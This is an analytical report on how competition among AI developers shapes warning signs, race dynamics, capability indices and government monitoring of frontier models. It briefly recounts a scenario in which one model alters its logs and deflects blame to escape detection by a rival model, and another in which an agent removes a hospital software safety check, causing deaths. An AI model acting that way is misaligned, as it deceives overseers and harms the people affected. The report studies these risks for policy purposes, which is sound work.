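Much of this was public while it was happening. Within weeks of o1-preview's release, the programmer Jian Hu started an online list of papers and ideas for reproducing it. More than 5,000 people had bookmarked the list by 21 November, when Hu (2024) described the first Chinese models in *exploring openai o1 model replication*. *Reasoning Revealed*, a news report from the time, rated DeepSeek's preview about as good as o1-preview. Anyone could send it up to 50 messages a day for free, and it displayed the reasoning steps that OpenAI hid. Some internal use also became public. DeepSeek released another model, V3, on Christmas Day, and Willison noted that the company had trained it partly with R1, which was still unreleased.

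How long the copying took depends on the standard. DeepSeek had a comparable preview after about ten weeks and a model anyone could download after four months. On the broader set of tests Cloutier and colleagues used, open-weight models needed eight and a half months to catch up.

Replication this quick points to the many-team path, as do the matching mathematical results of 2026. It also shows that an advance is real and not a quirk of one company's tests, and an open-weight copy lets outsiders examine the method. But some copies are less independent than they look. A rival that trains on the leader's outputs, as a fast follower might, has shown only that it can learn from the leader's model. Outsiders also can't see replication of an advance until someone has revealed the advance itself.

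### Customers, rivals and incidents

When customers can choose between similar products, their preferences provide evidence that is missing from test scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on the agent tests that Cloutier and colleagues ran, but users found Opus more reliable for real work. They also still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work over Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with a higher score. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, but this is less likely to mislead customers who try two models on the same job.

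Rivals can also test each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's public models and published the results. A competitor has the expertise to find faults and, unlike the developer's own staff, has no reason to hope there are none.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on *AI 2027*, describes a scenario in which the three leading American companies start 2027 only a month apart. In October the president orders the best models of two of them to test each other. Within a week the models run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. One model grows more confident, correctly, that the other is working against its own developer. But the accused model has already altered its logs, and it casts suspicion on its accuser, so the human scientists get an ambiguous result. The president shuts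 down the accused model anyway, and the country still has the other company's model to fall back on.

Even honest models might miss the same problem if they are too alike. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when similar AI agents fail together, they can appear to agree, and none of them raises an alarm. A clean result from a rival's model is therefore less reassuring if both models were trained on much the same data.

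Incidents should also become more common because more companies are running more systems with different safeguards. If one careful leader had one serious incident a year, five equally careful companies, each with as many users, would have about five. Outsiders would learn about more ways AI can go wrong, often from companies that don't have the best model.

### Why more signs can give less warning

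More frequent releases make each step smaller. If AI improved at a constant yearly rate, a release every 51 days would bring roughly a quarter of the improvement that a release every 213 days did. Someone who judges each release separately could reasonably decide seven times in a year that it doesn't call for action, even if the whole year's progress would have alarmed them had it arrived at once.

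Even an important advance can look like an ordinary release. o1-preview scores 134 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, only four points more than a model Anthropic had released in June 2024. It did slightly worse than that model on a test of difficult science questions, scoring 50 per cent against 54. Its large gains in mathematics were visible on the separate tests but mostly hidden in the combined score.

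Public contests can also lead observers to overlook important work elsewhere. While OpenAI and Google took turns leading the best-known reasoning tests, Anthropic never seriously competed on them. It was making Claude the standard tool for automated coding, and coding agents then became the next big change in the industry.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of models rises. A testing body might have a test that catches 95 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. If it tests five models a year and one is dangerous, about 70 per cent of its alarms will be real. If competition raises the number of models to 40 and still only one is dangerous, there will be about four false alarms for every real one. Officials would then have good reason to take each alarm less seriously, even though the test is as accurate as before.

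People may also get used to incidents. Each one that ends without catastrophe seems to show that such incidents are survivable. That would be a fair conclusion if the systems stayed the same, but the next incident will probably involve a more capable one. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complained that a real confrontation between two nuclear powers had attracted little concern because the tech world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays. One journalist's complaint does not prove that people have stopped reacting, but a muted response to such a serious near miss is what we would expect if they were getting used to incidents.

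A strong reaction may not be enough either. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, an AI agent updates the software that dispenses medicine in a group of hospitals and removes a safety check to make it faster. Four patients die, and the logs show that the agent had identified the risk of an overdose. There are protests in several states, Congress passes a law on testing, and the developer raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4 to 9 per cent. But the developer then starts using its next model internally, although it cannot rule out that the same fault has become harder to detect, because a rival is pulling ahead and it does not think it can wait.

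Competitive pressure also affects what companies disclose. A company that reports a near miss gives its competitors a sales argument and regulators a reason to act, while a company that keeps quiet looks safer. Published incident counts may therefore reflect companies' candour as much as the level of danger. Competitors have a motive to expose each other's failures, which helps bring them to light, but the public may dismiss their claims because of that motive.

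### Critch's account of harm without a decisive event

All this assumes there is some dangerous model or incident to notice. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2021 that many competing systems could destroy humanity without any such model or incident. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes processes that continue no matter who performs each part. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It hardly matters who is in front, and it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to hold back one member.

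In his main story, the "production web", competing firms sell software that manages companies better than people do. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated ones begin to trade mainly with each other, since they negotiate faster. They also replace their staff, offering generous retirement packages. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Goods become cheap and plentiful. Nobody can make a case against the companies under competition law, because that would require showing that consumers are worse off, and they aren't. Even the companies' own board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone is certain that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' well-defended facilities for basic needs and cannot stop them. Eventually the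 companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

Critch then changes who does what. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the booming companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce more remains. Fixing or closing one company would not be enough, so Critch wants to make individual systems safer and reduce the competitive pressure between them.

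An observer in this world would see plenty of signs but no obvious moment to act. Companies have replaced managers and countries have relaxed rules before, and falling prices look like good news. Tracking gradual changes, such as the share of trade that no person on either side approves, would make more sense, but even that might not leave much time to act. In the fastest version, automated trading organisations have arrangements with almost every major company 150 days after the first software appears. For much of that time, only well-connected executives and intelligence agencies notice how much of the economy these organisations influence.

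Critch's "flash war" would come with even less warning. Two countries each use AI to detect attacks, and each threatens total retaliation. A malfunction in one system then starts a war that kills everyone. Keeping people in charge of the final decision does not help if they have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. The malfunction may come without warning, but the detection systems and retaliation policies that make it fatal could be public knowledge for years beforehand.

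A fair objection to the production web is that a company whose AI really served its owners could be just as automated, win just as many contracts, and spend the proceeds on what its owners wanted. Competition would then be fatal only if the systems already had the wrong goals, which testing might reveal. Critch's companies do have this problem, because their real objectives are opaque and came from training for business success. His story therefore depends on bad objectives as well as competition, and the slow version also depends on governments failing for years to solve a problem they can partly see.

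### A race in which the fastest team wins

Competition can also make an individual system more likely to be dangerous, because a team can gain speed by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off as a simple game. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c − s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

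| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| The team wins and its AI works | 1 |
| A rival wins and its AI works | 1 − *e* |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity between teams is *e*. When it is 0, teams don't mind who succeeds, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

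Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1, out of a maximum of 2, with complete enmity between them, and both know both figures. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.9. The weaker team could then choose 0.1, score 1.0 and win. It would have only a 10 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, but it gets nothing if it loses. To prevent this, the stronger team has to cut its safety to 0.3, the difference between the two capabilities. It then wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

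If each team knows only its own capability, its equilibrium safety level in this example is half its capability. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.7 and wins with a 30 per cent chance of disaster. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety, so there is no risk. The same two teams face a risk of 70, 30 or 0 per cent, depending only on what they know.

A weaker rival changes the result. With capabilities of 1.4 and 0.2, a leader that knows both figures can afford complete safety, while a leader that knows only its own still accepts a 30 per cent risk. So knowledge is dangerous when teams are close and helpful when they are far apart. The formulas give these average risks across all possible capabilities, again with a maximum of 2 and complete enmity:

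| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams add to the danger in two ways. When nobody knows any capabilities, each of five teams expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. A small cut in safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as it would with two teams. When everyone knows every team's capabilities, extra teams tend to narrow the gap between the best two, from an average of 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

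Even so, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities, because the weak ones take the most risk and are less likely to win against a larger field. With a maximum capability of 6 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. In the two-team example, halving it cuts the risk from 42 to 23 per cent when every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

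These percentages are not forecasts for AI. The game has a single round and a single prize, and the team with the best score always wins. Real developers have released one model after another and quickly copied each other, which gives them less reason to risk everything to be first. They might behave more like the teams in the game if they believed the next model would decide the winner.

### When it helps to know how strong rivals are

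The conclusion about information depends heavily on the rule that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a rule that allows for luck. In their model of two competing states:

*chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))*

The lead is the difference between the two states' scores, and *m* is how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 2 and more than 99 per cent of the time if *m* is 50. In the limit, as *m* grows, the state with the higher score always wins, as in the 2013 model.

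When luck matters, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so two closely matched states have less reason to do it. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of both states' capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In their main example, with high enmity, public knowledge becomes riskier when *m* reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. Below that, it is safer for the states to know each other's strength. The risk is never higher when neither state knows even its own strength, but a government could hardly arrange that.

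Their historical cases illustrate both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented some of that race. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, is a case of accurate information speeding up a race. It was a very public sign that a close rival was ahead, and President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, accelerated the American satellite programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

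It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when a technology builds on an existing one and developers know what their effort will achieve. The AI industry has improved mostly by adding computing power, which fits that description and suggests that public rankings of closely matched companies could encourage recklessness. A race for an undiscovered method would depend more on luck. A rival can also learn how far behind it is from the same test score that alerts a government, because the people who publish warning signs cannot choose who reads them.

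Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's work can cause a disaster, as seems likely with AI. Each state then takes less care, because its own precautions protect it less. If both states affect safety equally, enmity is complete and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, they choose half the level of safety they would if only the winner's work mattered, unless the risk in that case was already zero.

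A race can be dangerous even when the competitors are far apart. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states use technologies before learning to make them safe. In the model, a moderately hostile state that is behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, but when hostility is high, a larger gap increases the risk.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions in which even a frightening warning would not stop the race. In its model, teams race as if the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe, because a team that holds back still suffers the disaster if a rival goes ahead and fails, and loses the prize if the rival succeeds. Better evidence of danger would then change the teams' beliefs without changing their behavior, unless they could also trust each other to stop.

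### What players did in simulated races

Simulation games give some idea of how people behave in such a race, though the designers decide how AI advances and what can go wrong. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes the board game *Intelligence Rising*, in which typically four teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours.

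In 2024 the game's facilitators looked back on 43 games played over four years. They reported that races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust, and an unexpected crisis could completely change a game's direction. These are the facilitators' impressions of games they ran themselves, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it would.

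RAND has since run a different kind of exercise, in which players advise the American president during an AI crisis. Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 sessions in a year, which used nine scenarios and took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarised six sessions of one scenario. Players first learned from intelligence reports that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it called AGI, and asked for government support.

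The players had two dramatic warning signs to judge. They could not be sure that China's timetable was realistic or that the company's claim was correct. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who expected whoever reached AGI first to gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly for itself.

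Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reported that leading AI laboratories were running Pentagon-style war games, apparently to prepare for a political revolt against their products. If so, the laboratories think at least one kind of incident would be too serious for the public to get used to.

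## How to tell which path the world is on

To judge which path AI is on, outsiders need to know how large the jumps in capability are and how long the leading team stays ahead. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a rough measure of both, but only for models that companies have released.

### One scale for all models

No single benchmark works for long. Early models fail almost every question on a hard test, and a few years later the best models answer almost all of them. Many pairs of models have also never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI to get round both problems. They give each model one number, its capability *C*, and each benchmark two, its difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for how sharply scores rise with capability:

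*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))*

A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 130 would score 12 per cent, and a model at 150 would score 88 per cent. Models at 170 and 180 would both score more than 99 per cent, so we would need a harder benchmark to tell them apart.

Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. An old model tested only on an easy benchmark can be compared with a new one tested only on a hard benchmark if a third model has been tested on both. The calculation does not use release dates or computing power, so the steady rise in estimated capability comes from the scores themselves.

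Epoch AI sets the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete in tests by METR, an independent evaluator. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little under four weeks of progress.

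A single score inevitably leaves out some differences between models. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis that found a second pattern in the scores, nicknamed "Claudiness", in which a model is good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI score even if it is the best in the world at its speciality. Epoch AI also thinks developers of open-weight models tailor them to well-known tests more than other developers do.

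### How long the leaders have stayed ahead

GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days. The 17 models that led between February 2024 and June 2026 held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. If it counted only clear differences, several of these leads would be moderately longer.

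Seven weeks is how long a model usually leads, but a company can overtake its own model. Grouping the record-setting models in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 by company gives a different picture:

| Company with the best released model | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 to 31 March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | to 16 April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | to 18 November 2025 | 216 |
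| Google | to 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | to 9 June 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | to at least 1 September 2026 | 84 |

OpenAI was ahead for 83 per cent of this time, so one could describe the same two years as rapid turnover or as the dominance of one company. The clock-time lead, which is the number of days until another company released a model within one point of the record-setting one, helps to settle which description is better. Across the 13 record-setting models in this period, the median lead was 56 days and the longest was 130. OpenAI was usually in front, but never by more than about four months. Even GPT-4's longer lead fell 13 days short of the Centre for Future Generations' one-year threshold for a clear front-runner.

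The companies further behind are still within months of the leaders. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025. This estimate favors the open models, because it counts one as caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If an open model must score higher to count as caught up, the lag is six months. The average gap of 8 points equals about seven months of progress at the current rate. Sytsma advised governments to watch for gaps that stop shrinking and start growing, but a change from three months to four is too small to show this has happened.

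Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Later scores put them near the lower end of that range. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July 2026. The best American model had passed that level on 5 March, a little over four months earlier. No Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3 by 1 September, when the lag had grown to almost six months. The measured lag therefore depends partly on how recently a leading Chinese model was released.

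Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed. This need not contradict Epoch AI, because Fogelson and colleagues showed that two models' scores can converge on a test with a maximum score while one model stays months ahead of the other.

By autumn 2026 all the leading companies had newer models. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index. The release had not put OpenAI back in the lead there, which fits the pattern of companies staying close together.

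### The models the index does not see

The main flaw of the ECI is that it covers only models with enough public test results, which in practice means released ones. If the index had existed in February 2023, it would not have included GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training about six months earlier and which went on to lead for almost a year.

Epoch AI's September 2026 table has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but had given only to selected organisations. Epoch AI says such unreleased models may make its estimate of the gap between open and closed models too small.

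Even if OpenAI and Anthropic are eight weeks apart in public, their unreleased models could therefore be almost level or much further apart. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how much unreleased models can matter. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. This estimate was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The public ECI showed no sign of such a change in September. The best score was 162.5, slightly below the 165 or so predicted by the trend since 2024.

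### How to detect an acceleration

A faster trend could mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research, or that someone has found a better method. Ho and colleagues used simulated data, for which they knew the right answer, to test how quickly outsiders could detect a speedup.

The researchers assumed that model capability rises in a straight line and then, in a given year, starts to rise 2, 4 or 8 times as fast, while new benchmarks get harder at a steady rate. From this they generated the test scores that outsiders would see, added random noise, and estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone. They then fitted two straight lines to the best models' estimated capabilities, using a computer to find where the lines should meet. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

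With a moderate amount of noise, this method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27 per cent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

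The method's weakness is that it raises false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress with no acceleration, the method still reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of time observed. If progress accelerated in 10 of 100 periods and the method caught every case, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so only 23 per cent of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

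The delay of two or three months starts when the faster progress reaches public models. If a company used its improved models internally for six months first, outsiders would detect the change eight or nine months after it began. If the leader stopped releasing models altogether, outsiders would not detect the change this way.

### The speed-up of 2024

There has been one clear acceleration since 2023, and three analyses agree fairly well on its size.

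| Analysis | Rate before | Rate after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 0.35 a year, in their own units | 0.69 a year | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 ECI points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | 6 points a year for models without reasoning | 14 points a year for reasoning models | over 2 |

Ho and colleagues set their threshold for detecting an acceleration at a doubling of the rate of progress, so a ratio of 1.95 fell just short. The method, which often raises false alarms, would therefore have missed the one real acceleration in the record. They also found that a forecast made in September 2024 from the old trend would have only slightly underestimated the following year's models, so a real and important acceleration can look unremarkable for a year.

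Epoch AI dates the change to 8 April 2024, with a 90 per cent interval from March 2023 to August 2024, although OpenAI did not release the first reasoning models until September. The estimate is probably early because the method requires the trend lines before and after the change to meet. Reasoning models brought a sudden gain as well as a faster trend, so the faster line must start earlier to reach their level without a jump. In Epoch AI's later analysis, which allows a jump, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models. At the old rate of 6 points a year, that is about nine months of progress, far short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts found to be rare.

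The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible trends on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three: the ECI, METR's task lengths and a mathematics index. All three depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed a steady trend. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

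Anyone can use the trend to check later models. It predicts a best score of about 169 in early December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 165 to 175. A new record above 175 by then would suggest a jump or another acceleration, while a score of 172 would be ordinary.

### Signs of when and signs of how

Most published indicators of progress are designed to distinguish short timelines from long ones, and are much less useful for telling which path the world is on. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, regards METR's measure of task length as the best single benchmark to watch. It tracks the coding and research skills that AI would need to speed up its own development. Many people expect it to eventually rise faster and faster, since a system that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. Sarma and colleagues'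 triggers, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own, are also better for distinguishing timelines than paths.

If the length of tasks AI can complete started doubling every month, advanced AI would probably be closer on all three paths. That pace would help identify the path only if we also knew who had achieved it and how soon others followed. The indicator is also becoming less useful, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable, and its estimate had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, up from 2 seconds in 2019.

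### Turning evidence into odds

Bayes' rule combines such evidence by multiplying the starting probability of each path by how likely the evidence would be on that path, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent. This works only if the paths do not overlap, so "breakthrough" here covers any arrival through a large jump, and the other two paths cover arrival without one.

Suppose the three paths start out equally likely, and the evidence is that the best released model has changed often since 2024. All the likelihoods here are illustrative.

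| Path | Starting probability | Likelihood of rapid turnover | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.133 | 36% |
| Single team | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 9% |
| Many teams | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 55% |

The evidence counts heavily against a single team but hardly distinguishes a breakthrough from many teams. Someone who shares Byrnes's views might start with 80 per cent on a breakthrough and 10 per cent on each of the other two paths. After seeing the evidence, that person would put 82 per cent on a breakthrough, 3 per cent on a single team and 15 per cent on many teams. So two people can agree on every score in the index and still disagree about the path almost as much as before.

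The lead has passed to a new model 17 times since GPT-4, but these changes have the same causes, such as public research and similar access to chips, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 17. Multiplying by the likelihoods above once for each change would count the same evidence several times and put the probability of the many-team path too high, at 99.9 per cent.

### Why a calm period proves little

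A few years of steady progress do not rule out a breakthrough, because steady progress is also what one would usually see before one. Suppose that a breakthrough, if one is coming, has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. A calm year then has a 90 per cent chance of occurring on the breakthrough path. If a calm year is certain on the other two paths, observing one lowers the probability of a breakthrough only from 36 to 34 per cent, and observing five in a row lowers it to 25 per cent.

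If breakthroughs came with warning signs, as Byrnes's critics expect, a calm period would be better evidence that none was close. A year with no early, expensive version of a new method would then make a breakthrough in the next few months less likely.

### What a hidden lead does to the odds

The likelihood of 0.1 for a single team is low on the assumption that a team far ahead would stay at the top of the public rankings. But if the leader kept its best models private, the rankings would show only its weaker releases trading places with other companies' models.

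Suppose a leading team has an even chance of hiding its lead in this way, and that if it does, rapid turnover is as likely as it is with many teams. The likelihood of rapid turnover with a single team is then the average of 0.1 and 0.6, which is 0.35. The revised probabilities are 30 per cent for a breakthrough, 26 per cent for a single team and 44 per cent for many teams. This assumption about secrecy nearly triples the probability of a single team, even though outsiders have observed the same things.

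More public test scores cannot solve this problem, because outsiders need evidence about unreleased models, such as the mathematical proofs that both OpenAI and Anthropic produced with internal models in autumn 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how the odds can change within a few months. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and restricted it to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. At the time, this was how one might expect a single leading team to behave.

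The jump was real but moderate. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, while its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. For general ability, Anthropic used its own version of the ECI. *Over eight months of progress in two* calculated that Anthropic had made at least half a year of ordinary progress in about two months, which would put the model roughly four to six months ahead of the old trend.

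Scores on Anthropic's index are not directly comparable with scores on Epoch AI's. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and shares few results with the public index. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and long tasks, while high scores on Epoch AI's depend more on mathematics. He would focus more on Anthropic's, because coding matters more for automating AI research. But outsiders cannot check that index, because most of its tests are private.

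The restricted model left one public trace. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. This suggests AI was finding flaws on a large scale. The spike is weaker evidence of how good the model was, because many organisations searching hard with a somewhat better tool could have produced it too. It also came two months after Anthropic's announcement, so it was more a confirmation than an early warning.

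Other models caught up quickly, though the speed depended on the ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with extra safeguards, which scored within a point of GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI. If Fable 5 is a fair guide to Mythos Preview's general ability, OpenAI had a public model at about that level in the same month that Anthropic announced the restricted Mythos Preview. Matching its hacking ability probably took longer. OpenAI restricted the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model in September, which suggests that it had reached a comparable level within about five months. Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index would be a better way to compare hacking ability, since it can include models without a general score.

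We can apply Bayes' rule to these events in order, starting from the odds that allow for a hidden lead. Suppose, again for illustration, that the April announcement had a probability of 0.4 with a single leading team and 0.2 on either of the other paths. Suppose also that the probability of rivals catching up within about five months was 0.4 on the breakthrough path, 0.1 with a single team and 0.6 with many teams.

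| Evidence so far | Breakthrough | Single team | Many teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid turnover, allowing for a hidden lead | 30% | 26% | 44% |
| April: Anthropic restricts a model that is well ahead of the trend | 24% | 41% | 35% |
| By September: rivals have apparently caught up | 27% | 12% | 61% |

In April, one could reasonably have thought a single leading team was the most likely path. By September, the same reasoning favoured many teams by a wide margin. A government that treated the April estimate as final might have built its whole policy around Anthropic.

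The September estimate is provisional too. Rivals had caught up with a model that Anthropic announced in April, but by then Anthropic had Model 2 and OpenAI had the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the two companies were still level because they couldn't test either of those newer models.

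## Monitoring: what each instrument can see on each path

Regulators, outside evaluators and employees have seven main instruments for learning about models that the public cannot test. These instruments work better on some paths than on others.

| Instrument | Breakthrough | One team far ahead | Many teams close together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips and data centres | Misses a method that needs few chips | Identifies likely leaders, but not hidden advantages in method | Gives a rough count of competitors |
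| Tests before release | Too late if the danger starts with internal use | Miss models that the leader never releases | Work best here, because companies release often |
| Reports on internal use | Miss models below the legal computing threshold | Useful if the leader is a large company, but miss government projects | Could help a regulator compare companies |
| Measures of automated research | Catch acceleration by AI, but not a discovery made by people | Could show a lead starting to grow | Show whether one company is accelerating or all are |
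| Incident reports | May come only with the catastrophe itself | Scarce if the leader is careful | Plentiful, but often about weaker models |
| Outside evaluators | Help only if they already know which group to visit | Can examine hidden models if the leader agrees | Can compare several companies' internal models |
| Whistleblowers | A small group has few people who could speak out | May be the first to reveal a hidden lead | Know one company's models but not its rivals' |

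### From public data to private reports

Early proposals for government monitoring relied on public information. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments track AI continuously, much as they track inflation or traffic. Officials would analyse research papers, follow benchmark scores, test products on the market for harm, and record who controlled the talent, data and computing power. One example to follow was a 2019 study by the American standards agency NIST, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some demographic groups.

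Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to have privileged access to company information, so officials would know only what an ordinary customer could find out. This was reasonable if, as they argued, the most important technologies grow out of research that is already attracting attention. It works less well when customers cannot use a company's most important model. They also predicted that without monitoring, companies would know more and more that governments did not, and that surprised politicians would write hurried laws.

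Governments have since built part of what the 2021 proposal called for. Britain and the United States have institutes that test models before release, while private groups such as Epoch AI do much of the trend tracking. Lawmakers have also gone beyond the proposal by requiring companies to hand over information that customers cannot get.

California's governor signed the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 aligned the act with California's law and gave New York's financial regulator broad power to make further rules.

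The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes into more detail, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it is voluntary. Companies can sign it to help them comply with the EU's binding AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing the Act's rules on these models on 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information, access to a model or its recall.

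### Chips and data centres

Governments and independent analysts can track chip sales, electricity demand and construction. A large data centre takes so long to build that they may learn of it before anyone has trained a model there. Few other instruments can give warning before the model exists.

Scale accounted for most of the frontier's progress between 2022 and early 2025, so it is reasonable to treat the organisations with the most chips as possible leaders. Chip counts are a poor guide to how far ahead any of them is, because two companies with equal clusters may have very different methods. Better techniques for distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites, would also make large projects harder to spot. The European Commission's code asks companies to report any technique that makes distributed training substantially easier.

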